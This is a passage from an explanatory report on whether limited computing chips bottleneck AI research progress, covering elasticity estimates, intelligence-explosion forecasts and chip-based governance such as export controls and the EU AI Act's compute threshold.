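pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × research labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it's below 1, extra labour can't make up for missing chips beyond a certain point. The table shows how many times faster progress would be with more labour and the same chips:

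| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI argued from an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing that any acceleration would soon end. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing typically cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers can also test many ideas on small models, whereas a washing machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines. Forethought considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely.

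Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of computing power and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace chips. When they counted near-frontier experiments (ones close in size to the largest training runs) instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero. That would mean that adding researchers without running more experiments would not speed up progress.

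The estimates differ because computing power got cheaper while the largest training runs got bigger. If compute per run grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar improves by 49%, each near-frontier experiment costs about 3.4 times as much as a year earlier. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looked like a switch to the cheaper input in the calculation that used the falling price of compute. In the one that used the price of each experiment, which rose faster than wages, it looked as if companies had to pay for experiments because nothing could replace them.

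Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Forethought has a good argument against relying on that second estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet algorithms have kept improving. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

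But some improvements may need scale to be useful at all, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality) and (training compute) × training compute

If algorithm quality counts only up to the level of training compute, a developer with algorithm quality of 100 and compute of 10 has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept buying more chips. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different methods.

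Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating. A 15% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly one point, so each new point would have to make research about 15% more productive to lead to another full point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points, which is a gain of about 9% a point. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, but the effect of each point also seems to be growing.

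A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines when AI could replace human researchers but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Forethought puts the chance of an intelligence explosion despite limited chips at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware.

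The dispute may matter less than it seems for the next few years. Across the elasticities in the table, ten times the research labour gives a speed-up of 1.8 to 3.2 times. The forecasts differ widely only when AI does hundreds or thousands of times as much research as people do now, and by then developers would probably have many more chips.

### Chips as a way to pace AI

If AI progress depends on chips, governments could try to slow it by controlling them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can count chips, find large data centres and deny access to particular users. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. CNAS says the current shortage gives the United States even more leverage, although it wants the country to use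 this to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI everywhere.

A limit on production would work slowly because existing chips keep running. In the earlier projection, the world has 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including 33 million sold that year. If governments froze yearly sales at that level, the total would still grow by 62% in 2027 and 38% in 2028. A limit on the size of training runs could take effect much sooner, but inspectors would need to know how companies were using their chips.

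Better algorithms would weaken either limit. Growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 15 each year, so a hundredfold gain takes 1.7 years. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the same gain would take 4.2 years. It would take longer if algorithmic progress needs more chips. The bottleneck dispute therefore also matters for policy, because governments would gain more control by limiting chips if the bottleneck is stronger.

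Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, and two more years of chip progress at the recent rate would cut this to about $6 million. Many more companies could then afford to exceed the threshold, while better algorithms would let others build equally capable models below it. Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed such thresholds under different assumptions, partly to judge whether the thresholds will remain useful for regulation.

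Critics also doubt that governments would cooperate. Limits in one country could move development to another, and the export controls on China have already led to smuggling and given Chinese chipmakers more reason to expand. But those controls are only a partial test of pacing, because Chinese developers could still learn from American models. If every country faced the same limits, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy.

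A temporary limit could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause on larger training runs, they could start much bigger ones as soon as it ended. Limiting chip production as well would reduce that jump, but it would leave fewer chips for medicine, science and ordinary services.

Local opposition is already slowing construction without such a policy. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that opponents stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is only about an eighth of what four hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026.
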